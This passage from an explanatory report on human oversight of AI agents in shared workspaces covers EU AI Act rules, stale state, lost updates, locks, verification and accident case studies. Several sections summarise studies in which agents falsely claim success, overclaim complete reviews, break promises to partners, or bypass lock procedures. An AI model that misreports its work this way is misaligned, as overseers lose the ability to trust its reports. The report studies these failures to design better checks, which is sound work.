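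Under paragraph 4(d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Under paragraph 4(e), they must be able to "intervene in the operation" of the system or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organization that uses it.

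To step in, a person needs the authority to intervene as well as a button to press. According to the explanatory page *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. They cover systems in use before those dates only if the systems' design changes significantly afterward. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

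Anton's migration of customer records would probably not count as high-risk, so he couldn't rely on Article 14 to get a better pause button. The article also sets no time limit for stopping the system. A provider still has to work out how soon the system could do irreversible harm, and how much of that time people need before they press the button.

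## How does the shared state come to disagree with the facts or the team's goals?

Suppose Anton presses the pause button at 14:05 on Saturday and the board changes to "paused". He believes that no more telephone numbers are losing their country codes. Whether he is right depends on what made the label change. The software may have changed it as soon as he pressed the button, after the copying agent confirmed the pause, or only after finding that no new records were arriving in the database.

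While records are still arriving, the board doesn't match the facts. An accurate entry can also mislead people if the team's goals have changed. Suppose Ruth set a Monday deadline because a sales campaign was starting that day, but the firm has since postponed the campaign by two weeks. The entry "Deadline: Monday" correctly records her decision, so the three agents keep rushing to meet it.

A growing gap between the shared state and either the facts or the team's goals is called *drift*. Software can often detect that an entry no longer matches the facts by checking the database, but it can't look up what Ruth wants now, so someone has to ask her.

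### Ordered, reported and actual

The "paused" label could rest on any of three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What Anton knows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He pressed the button at 14:05 | Somebody ordered a pause | The order never reached the agent |
| The copying agent confirmed the pause at 14:06 | The agent reported a pause | A second copy of the agent is still running |
| The new database has received no records since 14:06 | Copying had stopped when the software last looked | A failed batch is waiting to retry |

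A display can mislead people if it shows that an order was sent but not whether it was carried out. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release excess pressure, as it should, but failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated why the operators had failed to recognize what was happening. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but not whether the valve had closed. The Commission noted that the plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier.

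The operators took about two hours and twenty-two minutes to stop the leak, according to btw.media, although the hot drain pipe and the falling pressure both pointed to it. The President's Commission also blamed other equipment failures and poor training, but an operator who trusted the light had a reason to look for a different explanation of the other readings.

A workspace can also disagree with the facts if it records a change as soon as an agent requests it. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) examined 45 coding sessions between one developer and AI agents. Of the 3,548 edits the agents requested, 40 (1.1%) failed or were never confirmed. A board that updated at the moment of the request would have shown all 40 as made. Software can easily avoid this by showing an edit as "requested" until the tool confirms it.

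Even a tool's confirmation may cover less than people assume. For example, a mail server may accept a message that the customer never receives.

### False reports of completion

An agent can also report a result it didn't achieve. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete an email containing a secret, a made-up password. The agent had no tool for deleting email. Instead, it reset its own email setup, which removed its access to the message, and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues warn that a report like this creates "a false record of system state" on which people and other agents may base later decisions.

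*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 of those failures, or about 6% of all conversations. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in just under half of their failures.

The share was only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That may have exposed failures before the agent could claim success. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because there were only 15 false claims in that group and the telecom tasks differed from the rest in other ways too.

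Newer models make false claims too. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test in which agents control robots, agents wrongly claimed success in 15.0% to 34.2% of their failed attempts, depending on the agent. Agents can also succeed without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), one model reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. In a shared workspace, a colleague might then repeat finished work.

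An agent may also report a whole job as done when it has done only part of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files small enough for the models to process at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agents explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

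Often nobody knows whether a task marked complete was done correctly. In Khan and Kumar's sessions, the agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8%), the researchers found no check between the edit and the mark. Many of those edits may have been fine, and the developer may have tested some by hand. The figure comes from one person using one product, but it suggests that a team's board should distinguish "done" from "done and checked".

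An unnoticed mistake does more damage when later work depends on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, with each request starting from the code left by the previous one. The agents began each request in a new conversation and weren't told whether their earlier work was correct. On average, they completed 51% of the chains. Requests failed about twice as often when they started from broken code as when they started from working code. Harder projects explain only part of this difference, because the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when agents started from the original developers' code.

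### Checking by independent observation

Cuadron and Gupta also tested a small remedy. After each failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed, without explaining why, and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, but the repairs also increased the share of chains in which a working test broke, by 3 to 9 points.

The message helped because it came from tests the agent hadn't written and couldn't see. When models had to judge finished code on their own, they were right only 53% of the time. Advani found a similar weakness in AI judges that read a record of an agent's work. The best judge scored 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success, which doesn't help when the agent writes a confident message whether or not it succeeded.

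A check therefore has to examine the result itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as database fields, test results and transaction receipts. *Task-State Governance* (2026) uses a separate verifier that reads fresh images of the screen and doesn't share the acting agent's reasoning. The verifier looks for evidence that the agent made the intended change, then checks that the fields the agent should have left alone still have their old values. The second check would have caught the missing country codes on Saturday, since the copying was supposed to preserve the numbers.

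*StructAgent* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had to fill 21 spreadsheet cells with the host cities of three conferences over seven years. When the agent claimed to be finished, the software checked the spreadsheet before accepting the claim. It rejected the claim when only eight cells were complete and accepted it later when all 21 were.

The checker also has to look in the right place. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to analyze a company's employees but had invented a table of 12. Without a biasing cue, a checker searched the company's real tables, found 240,124 current employees, and concluded that the agent hadn't done the work. When the researchers gave the checker a biasing cue, it counted the 12 invented records and never opened the real tables, though it had seen them listed. If Anton asks someone to "confirm that the copying went fine",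 he may be giving a similar cue.

Even a direct measurement can be wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* mentions a laboratory sensor that produces plausible numbers after a calibration fault, and an agent that makes the right change in the wrong account. Anton should make sure the checking agent is connected to the live database, not a test copy.

This checking takes time and computing power. A full check in *VeriCUA* (2026), which verifies what agents did on a computer, takes tens of tool and model calls, about ten times as many as asking a model for a single verdict. It suits a review after the work better than a check while someone waits. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) suggests that teams can save much of that time and computing power by choosing the right moment to check. When coding agents' decisions were checked as they were about to finish, the checks covered 4% of steps and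 raised the total cost by 29%, and the agents solved 76.6% of tasks. When the checks ran every five steps, they covered 21% of steps, and the agents solved about as many tasks (75.0%).

Teams shouldn't leave the amount of checking to the agents' habits. In a game described in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents paid a coin each time they checked a partner's answer, and they checked less once the partner had been reliable for several rounds. Checking less is sensible while the partner's work stays the same. But the copying agent had finished its thirty good batches before the telephone rule changed, so they were no evidence that it would get the thirty-first right.

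### When the team's intentions have changed

A database check can confirm that the agents did what the record specifies, but not that the record still describes what the team wants. Lindley and colleagues studied how records stop matching a team's goals in three groups, including their own.

| Group | Participants and period | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific team working with biological data | Four people in technical, scientific and computational roles; March to June 2026 | Two group interviews, four individual interviews, five observed working sessions, selected chats with an AI assistant |
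| Machine-learning research team | Seven researchers and managers; February to June 2026 | A workshop, seven individual interviews, a follow-up survey |
| The researchers' own team | Users of a shared repository called the Assembly; March to October 2026 | Written reflections, meeting transcripts, and the repository's files and their history |

The scientific team kept its notes, data definitions and earlier work in a common repository. Its members often gathered around one agent session to decide what to ask for. They argued, reframed the problem and agreed on an answer, but only part of this discussion reached the prompt or the written specification. A colleague with different expertise would later receive the agent's code and analysis without the reasons for doing the analysis that way. The missing reasons mattered most at these handoffs because the team needed biologists, statisticians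 and engineers to check different parts of the work.

In the machine-learning team, interpretations diverged between meetings. The team set objectives each quarter, planned work in two-week periods, and met weekly in smaller groups. Members sometimes believed they shared an objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success. Nobody objected, because nobody knew there was a disagreement. Agents made this harder to notice by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow, and nothing compared that output with what the team intended.

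The researchers' own team had written its goals in files that agents consulted first, but it often didn't update them when its thinking changed in meetings or in work with agents. The repository included 186 meeting transcripts, which contained much of the newer thinking, but it didn't include conversations with agents. People also had trouble telling which material an agent was using. An old goal in a prominent file could therefore influence an agent more than a decision from last week's meeting.

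Lindley and colleagues built their framework partly on these cases, so the cases illustrate it but don't test it. They also used AI to help analyze the two outside teams, and they may have been too familiar with their own workspace to judge it objectively. We can't tell from the study how common these problems are, but it describes three plausible ways a team with an extensive record can still lose track of its goals.

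### Build, act, drift, rebuild

The framework includes a cycle with four stages:

- *Build*: the participants work out enough of a common basis to act on. Ruth and Anton agree that an "active" customer is one who has bought something in the past two years.
- *Act*: people and agents rely on that basis, and their actions change the situation. Once the copying agent has used the definition for sixty batches, changing it means more work.
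- *Drift*: interpretations move apart. After talking to her sales staff, Ruth starts to include people who have asked for a quote but haven't bought anything yet.
- *Rebuild*: the participants renew the basis for their next action. Ruth and Anton discuss the new group and decide whether to copy it before Monday.

The stages can overlap, and the team may go back and forth between them several times a day. Rebuilding doesn't have to produce full agreement. Ruth and Anton only need to agree on which records the agent copies next.

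A team can't hold a meeting every time someone's view shifts a little. Lindley and colleagues therefore focus on *consequential moments*, when someone is about to act on an entry whose current status is uncertain, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Warning signs include an action that is hard to reverse, a transfer of responsibility, and a commitment to one interpretation over another. Clear examples are a handoff and a person's return to work that continued without them.

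The switch on Sunday evening is a consequential moment for Anton because the sales staff will rely on the new database from then on. Copying another batch usually isn't one, since the old database still has the records.

A team can estimate when an extra check is worth its cost. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a condition for agents that are about to act on stored information. In a simplified version, where the check always gives the right answer, let *p* be the chance that the entry is wrong, *H* the harm from acting on a wrong entry, *W* the cost of holding off, and *C* the cost of the check. The expected costs are

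- acting without a check: pH
- holding off: W
- checking first, and holding off only if the entry is wrong: C + pW

Suppose Anton is about to erase the old database because an entry says that every active customer has been copied. He thinks there is a 5% chance that the entry is wrong, in which case the firm would need 400 hours to rebuild the missing records. Keeping the old database for another month would take 10 hours of work, and a full comparison would take two. The expected work is 20 hours if he erases the database unchecked, 10 if he keeps it, and 2.5 if he checks first and keeps it only if the entry is wrong, so he should check. If the entry only determined which batch to rerun, and a mistake would waste one hour, the expected loss from acting unchecked would be three minutes, and the two-hour check would not be worthwhile.

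An unreliable check may be useless when the stakes are very high. Suppose the check gives the right answer only 90% of the time, whether or not the entry is correct. After a favorable result, the chance that the entry is wrong falls from 5% to about 0.6%. If a mistake would mean losing 4,000 hours, the expected loss from erasing the database would still be about 23 hours, compared with 10 for keeping it. Anton would keep it whatever the result, so he should either find a better check or skip this one and save two hours. The probabilities in such a calculation are usually guesses, but a rough guess is often enough to tell which entries need a check.

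### Question loops, review dates and recorded reasons

The scientific team used *question loops* to find differences before an agent began work. The agent asked structured questions one at a time, and the team discussed each answer. The team then revised its plan, went through more questions, and let the agent start only when the plan was final. The three colleagues with different answers to the same question discovered their disagreement this way. In Anton's workspace, a useful question would be "Does someone with an open quote but no purchases count as active?"

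A question loop takes up everyone's time, so the agent should ask only questions whose answers would change what happens next. Someone also has to record the answers and the main reasons, or they will be lost at the next handoff. The team's members said they left these sessions with a clearer shared understanding, but nobody has yet measured whether question loops lead to fewer mistakes than an ordinary planning meeting.

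A question loop at the start can't catch later changes to a goal, so a team can also give an entry a *review date*. After that date, the workspace marks the entry as unconfirmed until its owner renews it. For a weekend job, the review might be due at a specific time, such as 16:00 on Sunday, shortly before the switch. An event often works better than a date. For example, Ruth could ask to review the deadline whenever the campaign moves. Until she has reviewed it, agents could continue with work that is easy to undo but hold anything irreversible.

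Too many review dates would produce another stream of requests that people approve without reading. Most entries don't need a review date, but the goal, the deadline and the definition of an active customer do, because many other tasks depend on them.

Recording the reasons for a decision makes these reviews quicker and can also prompt them. If the entry is "Monday, because the campaign starts then", anyone who hears that the campaign has been postponed can see that the deadline may no longer be necessary. An agent could watch the campaign calendar and raise the question itself. It shouldn't change the deadline, though, because Ruth may have had other, unrecorded reasons for choosing Monday.

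### Disagreement worth keeping

One could object that a team that keeps repairing its common understanding will end up thinking alike. Anton and Ruth know different things, and a good plan needs both views. If an agent merged their comments into one agreed summary, Anton's doubts about the telephone rule might disappear from the record when somebody should look into them.

Lindley and colleagues agree that some differences are useful and say systems should preserve them. They call a difference harmful when it leads people to expect incompatible actions. Suppose Ruth is confident about the migration and Anton is worried. They can leave that difference unresolved, and Anton's worry may lead him to inspect batches that Ruth would have skipped. But if Ruth has told the sales staff that the switch is at 18:00 while Anton is planning it for 20:00, they have to settle the time before 18:00.

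Members of the machine-learning team thought they agreed while their interpretations diverged. This suggests that open disagreement wasn't the problem, and an argument would have revealed the difference sooner. Independent views also help with checking, because a checker who expects a particular answer may stop looking too early.

Some disagreements are harmless for days and then become urgent. Ruth and Anton can disagree about what "active" means while the copying agent works through customers who qualify under both definitions. When it reaches people who have only asked for a quote, it has to either copy them or leave them out. Ruth owns the goal, so she decides. Anton's objection stays on record so the team can reconsider if he turns out to be right.

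## What happens when participants act on different copies of the shared state?

Anton can make a mistake even when the board is correct, if he acts on the page he loaded ten minutes ago. Participants work from copies of the shared state, and a copy doesn't always update when the original changes.

A person's copy is what the screen last showed, or what they remember of it. Anton may read an entry, take a phone call, and then act on his memory of the entry.

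An agent's copy of the shared state is in its *context*, the text the model processes each time it produces a response. When an agent reads a file or queries a database, the software adds the result to the context and usually leaves it there. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoAgent* that this design is fast because the model can reuse its earlier computation as long as the earlier text stays the same. But an agent that has read a value of 100 will keep working with 100 after someone changes it to 50, unless it reads the value again or the software adds the change to its context.

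Agents also make copies of copies when they write plans, summaries and messages. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, warns that an old summary can override newer evidence when a memory search ranks it higher and nothing marks it as expired.

### A stale read and a lost update

A *stale read* occurs when a participant acts on a value that has since changed. Suppose Anton pauses the copying at 14:05 on Saturday and then corrects the telephone rule:

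- *14:10*: The checking agent reads version 3 of the rule, which keeps only the last ten digits of each number.
- *14:15*: Anton puts version 4 into use, which copies the whole number.
- *14:20*: The copying agent reads version 4 and uses it to repair batch 31.
- *14:25*: The checking agent compares batch 31 with version 3, which is still in its context, and reports that the telephone numbers are wrong.
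- *14:30*: Anton sees the report and stops the repair, although the repair was working.

The checking agent applied its rule correctly, so reviewing its reasoning would not reveal the problem. Anton could find the problem quickly if the report included which version of the rule the agent used.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) defines this kind of error by the order of three events. Participant A reads a value, B writes a different one, and A then writes something based on the old value:

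A's read < B's write < A's write

In the example, these times are 14:10, 14:15 and 14:25, with the checking agent's report as its write.

In a *lost update*, one participant's change erases another's. Suppose the workspace has a list of customers whose records the agents must not copy.

| Time | Event | List in the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | Anton opens the list | 40 names |
| 15:01 | The mapping agent reads the list | 40 names |
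| 15:02 | Anton adds a customer who has asked the firm to delete her data, and saves the list | 41 names, including hers |
| 15:03 | The mapping agent adds a test account to its own copy and saves that | 41 names, without hers |

The workspace accepted both saves, and Anton still expects to see 41 names, so he has no reason to suspect that one is missing. An append-only log would contain his edit, but someone would have to think to look there. The software could have avoided the loss by storing each change as "add this name" instead of replacing the whole list.

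Lyu and colleagues measured a stale read between two agents on a live group of servers. The first agent had to repair every service running a faulty version of its program. The second had to set up a *canary*, a trial copy of one service that would later receive a small share of real traffic. The first agent began by listing the services. At 4.5 seconds, the second agent read its service's version, which was still the faulty one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that version. At 8.2 seconds, the first agent repaired the three faulty services on its list, which didn't include the canary. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still faulty.

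If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the good version. Database designers call a system *serializable* if participants working at the same time always produce a result they could also have reached by working one after another. The two agents changed different services, so giving each its own part of the system to change would not have prevented the fault.

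Developers have reported such problems. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, sorted 944 reports from 21 projects and found that 14.7% concerned memory and state. In one report, an agent often couldn't see what the previous agent had stored. In another, the results of some agents working in parallel were missing from the final state, which is a form of lost update. The 14.7% is a share of reported problems, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. It also includes other problems, such as contexts that grow too long.

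### How likely is a stale copy?

The chance that a copy is out of date depends on how often the fact changes and how long ago the participant refreshed it. Suppose the fact changes at random, an average of λ times per hour. The participant refreshes the copy every T hours and is equally likely to act at any moment between refreshes.

The chance that the fact has not changed u hours after a refresh is e^(−λu). Its average over the whole interval is

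(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λu) du = (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

The chance of a stale read is therefore

1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

With one change every eight hours on average and a refresh every two hours, λT is 0.25 and the chance is about 11.5%.

Most decisions depend on several facts. If ten facts change independently, each at this rate, changes are ten times as frequent overall. If the participant refreshes all ten together, we can replace λ with 10λ, and the chance that at least one is out of date is about 63%.

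| Time between refreshes | One fact | At least one of ten facts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 36.8% | 90% |
| 2 hours | 11.5% | 63% |
| 30 minutes | 3.1% | 26% |
| 5 minutes | 0.5% | 5% |

Rereading just before acting works better than refreshing often. If Anton rereads all ten facts and acts one minute later, the chance that any of them has changed is about 2%, no matter how long ago his previous reading was.

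The formula counts every change, including those that wouldn't affect the decision, so it overstates the chance of a mistake. But it can understate that chance if Anton uses the average rate for the week, because changes tend to come in bursts. On a Saturday afternoon when several people and agents are repairing a fault, entries may change every few minutes, and this is also when people make most of their decisions. He should therefore use the rate for that afternoon.

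### Do agents notice that a value is old?

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an online shop that ships orders of $100 or more for free. An agent reads this minimum in a settings file, and someone then lowers it to $50. When asked whether a $60 order ships for free, the agent wrongly says no because it is still using the old minimum.

The researchers tested how often agents make this kind of mistake by having them answer 40 questions from a set of files. For each question, the researchers altered a fact in the files, let the agent read the altered version, then immediately restored the original. An answer was correct if it matched the restored files. Without these changes, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly.

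| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A notice that the file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A comparison of the old and new text, which the agent must view before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord, which corrects or removes the old text in the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice worked mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases in which it reread the file, and in only 6 of the other 22. The comparison was more reliable, but agents processed 60% to 83% more text with it than with no help. Concord, the researchers' own system, reduced the amount of text by 5% to 15%.

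Concord's perfect score comes from a small test in which every change came immediately after the agent's reading and went through a tool that Concord monitored. Concord would have missed a change made by another program. It also doesn't correct conclusions that the agent has already drawn. If the checking agent has written "batch 31 is faulty" in its plan, replacing version 3 with version 4 in its context leaves that sentence in place.

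Agents find it harder to recognize that a value is out of date when the new information doesn't mention the old value. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later says they have broken a leg. The researchers tested agents on each scenario in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact was still true, asked a question that assumed it was, and gave the agent a task that depended on the current situation.

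The best existing model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. When the old and new statements concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, it got 92% of the direct questions and 71% of the tasks right. But it rejected the false assumption in only 30% of the questions that contained one, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".

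The way people phrase their questions therefore matters. If Anton asks "Is version 3 still in use?", the agent is likely to check. If he asks "How long will the remaining batches take with version 3?", he passes his outdated copy to the agent, which may calculate an answer without checking. The scenarios were designed to be hard and come from conversations with personal assistants, so the percentages don't directly apply to a team's workspace. Newer models may also do better.

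An agent can have the current value in its context and still act on the old one. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 306 questions along with all the conversations needed to answer them. It got 36 wrong. AI judges attributed 16 of these errors, about 5% of all the questions, to the model using an outdated or incomplete version of a fact it had been given. The real figure is probably lower, since human reviewers blamed this cause less often. A better search tool could not have prevented these errors, because the model already had the conversations it needed.

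### Wrong expectations of a colleague

Participants can also be wrong about what their colleagues are doing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 programming tasks. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same program. They could message each other but worked in separate copies of the code, and software merged their changes at the end. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 25% of the tasks, about half as many as a single agent assigned both features.

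The researchers read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing, but the other worked as if it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. For example, one agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported adding it, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't verify the claim because it had no access to the other copy. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as unanswered questions.

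A shared workspace removes part of this difficulty by letting agents look at each other's work, but they may not look, or may not change their plans when they do. These models date from 2025, so their success rates are outdated, but the types of failure are still useful to know when designing a workspace.

### Version checks

A *version check* prevents the lost update in the list of customers. Suppose Anton and the mapping agent read version 7 of the list. Anton's save creates version 8. When the agent tries to save a change based on version 7, the software rejects it and sends back version 8. The agent adds its test account to version 8 and saves the result as version 9, which contains all 42 names. The software must compare the versions and save the change in a single step, because otherwise another participant could save a change between the two.

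Checking only the entry a participant is changing does not prevent the faulty canary, because nobody else was changing the canary. STORM, a system described in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), therefore checks every file the agent has read. If any has changed, STORM rejects the write, sends the current text of the file the agent wanted to change, and lists the other out-of-date files.

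On 16 software projects, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests with STORM and 63.8% when they worked in separate copies and merged them at the end. A single agent passed 66.4%. With two other models, STORM again did better than separate copies, but the single agent had a higher average than either. STORM's teams passed more tests in total with all three models because they did better on the large projects.

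These checks can reject a lot of good work, because agents often read far more than they need. If the copying agent has looked at fifty entries, a change to any of them blocks its next write. Lyu and colleagues tested a traditional method that makes the agent restart its whole task after such a conflict. On ten tasks with frequent conflicts, agents restarted about once per run. They finished 7% later than agents taking turns would have, and processed 83% more text.

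A system can reduce needless rejections by checking whether an action is still justified, even if some of the information behind it has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares the two kinds of check. Suppose the copying agent needs one gigabyte of free space for a batch. It reads that 50 gigabytes are free, but only 48 are left by the time it writes. A version check would reject the batch, while a check for one free gigabyte would let it through. The second check is more practical here, but it protects only against problems that somebody has written into the condition.

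### Temporary locks

With a *lock*, a participant reserves an entry before working on it, and everyone else has to wait. This avoids wasted work but can cause long delays, since an agent may spend minutes on a step that a database would finish in milliseconds. *S-Bus* (2026) points out that a single lock on all writes multiplies the delay by the number of agents.

Using many small locks lets more participants work at once, but they may block each other. If the copying agent has locked the mapping and needs the customer list, while the mapping agent has locked the list and needs the mapping, neither can continue. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, such *deadlocks* occurred 0.81 times per run on average, and agents with locks finished only 4% faster than agents taking turns. To end a deadlock, the software has to cancel one agent's task, which may already have had effects that can't be undone.

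Locks should expire so that a crashed agent or a colleague at lunch doesn't block everyone else. But an agent might then lock the telephone rule, stall for ten minutes, and write its change after the lock has expired and Anton has edited the rule. The workspace therefore also needs a version check.

The software also has to enforce the locks. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents claim files before writing to them, and the software rejects a claim on a file that another agent holds. Agents are only instructed to follow the rest of the procedure, and they typically depart from it when a teammate stalls. They still did better than agents with no coordination.

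### Automatic merging

Software can also let everyone edit at once and combine the changes, so nobody has to wait or start over. It often does this with *conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs), data structures designed so that all copies become identical once they have received the same changes, in any order.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) tested this with up to five agents writing small web applications together. In 600 runs, half in parallel and half in sequence, the software never failed to merge the agents' edits. Working in parallel made the agents 21% faster on one task and 39% slower on another. They were 13% slower overall, partly because they wrote much more code on some tasks.

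Identical copies can still contain contradictions. In some runs, two agents each defined the same item or treated the same data as different types. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated that 5% to 10% had such conflicts, but he also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These figures can't all describe the same thing, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

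### Notices and explicit tracking

Lyu and colleagues' method lets agents work without waiting and notifies them when a value they have read changes. The notified agent decides whether the change matters and, if it does, redoes only the affected steps. On the ten tasks, the method was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 15% more text. When agents didn't coordinate at all, only 13% of runs succeeded.

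This method relies on the agent's judgment, and in 5% of trials, agents using an inexpensive model misjudged whether a notice was relevant. The software also needs a way to undo each action that happened in the wrong order, so the method doesn't suit actions that can't be undone, such as sending a message to a customer.

*Explicit state tracking* is meant for agents that have both the old and the new value and may use the wrong one. Fan and colleagues built a system that extracts facts from each message and marks the ones that newer facts replace. It also flags facts that depended on a replaced one, and the agent answers only from facts that haven't been replaced. This requires an extra model call for every message.

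On 322 questions about changing facts, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 36.3% correctly with this system, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative using the same model and 14.9% when given the whole conversation instead. Marking replaced facts produced most of the gain. Flagging the facts that depended on them didn't help overall, partly because it also cast doubt on facts that were still correct. The researchers caution that their system follows much the same logic as their test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

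### Edits that merge cleanly but contradict each other

None of these remedies reliably catches two edits that are each reasonable but don't work together. Suppose the mapping agent reads version 3 of the telephone rule at 14:12 and immediately limits the new database's telephone column to ten characters, which is all that version 3 needs. At 14:15, Anton switches to version 4, which copies the whole number. The new database will then reject longer numbers or cut them short, depending on its settings.

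Every version check passes in this case. The mapping agent used the current rule, and Anton never looked at the column, so nothing he had read was out of date. Merging software would keep both edits, and a lock wouldn't have helped either, because the edits were made to different entries three minutes apart.

CooperBench provides some evidence that avoiding merge conflicts isn't enough for agents to work together successfully. With most models, agents that could send messages had significantly fewer merge conflicts than agents that couldn't, but they did not complete significantly more tasks. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

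Recorded reasons can help people find such conflicts. STORM asks agents to describe the purpose of each piece of code in a short comment. If the entry for the column said "ten characters, because version 3 of the telephone rule shortens numbers", Anton could search for entries that mention version 3 before replacing that version.

The team can also test the combined result. After each change to the mapping or the database, software could copy a few foreign customers' records and compare their telephone numbers with the originals. This would catch the short column even if nobody had predicted that conflict, but it would miss contradictions in data that nobody thought to compare.

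### The collision over Überlingen

A person who steps in with an incomplete picture can make matters worse. On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet were on a collision course over southern Germany. Both had an automatic collision-avoidance system. When two such systems detect a danger, they coordinate, and one tells its crew to climb while the other tells its crew to descend. The official report by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, published in 2004, gives this sequence in universal time:

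- *21:34:49*: The air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend.
- *21:34:56*: The automatic systems told the passenger jet's crew to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend.
- *21:35:03*: The controller repeated his instruction to the passenger jet's crew to descend.
- *21:35:32*: The aircraft collided. All 71 people on board died.

The controller gave his first instruction before the automatic systems had issued any commands, so it didn't contradict them. His second instruction contradicted their commands, which his display didn't show. The cargo jet's crew reported by radio that they were descending, but he didn't hear them. The passenger jet's crew followed his instruction instead of the automatic command, so both aircraft descended.

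The missing information was only one of several causes. The controller noticed the danger late. He was covering two workstations alone while maintenance work limited his equipment. The rules were also not clear enough about whether pilots should follow the controller or the automatic system. International rules now require pilots to follow the automatic system.

In a shared workspace, a person giving an agent an order similarly needs to see any other orders the agent is carrying out, including those from automatic safeguards. Suppose a safeguard detects the missing country codes at 14:06 and switches the copying agent from version 3 of the mapping back to version 2. Anton's screen still shows version 3. At 14:07 he tells the agent to "go back one version", and it switches to version 1.

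The order "use version 2" would have been safe whether or not his screen was up to date. The workspace could also send the version number on his screen with his order, and ask him to confirm the order if that version is no longer current. A pause or stop order should normally skip this check, because the person giving it may have no time to look again.

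## What has been observed when people and agents share a workspace?

Many of the tests described so far involved no people. Studies of people working with agents often measure output, such as how many advertisements a team produces. Some also examine how the participants divide the work and keep one another informed. To learn about human control, a study would also need to record what happened after a person stepped in, such as whether the agent stopped in time and whether the mistake happened again.

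### One person and one agent: Collaborative Gym

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built the test environment that Kotalwar and colleagues later used for their simulated teams. They also tried it with 99 real people, who together completed 50 sessions on each of three tasks: planning a trip, analyzing a table of data, and writing the related-work section of a research paper. Each person shared an editor and a chat panel with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both could act at any time, and the software notified the agent whenever the person sent a message or changed the shared part of the workspace.

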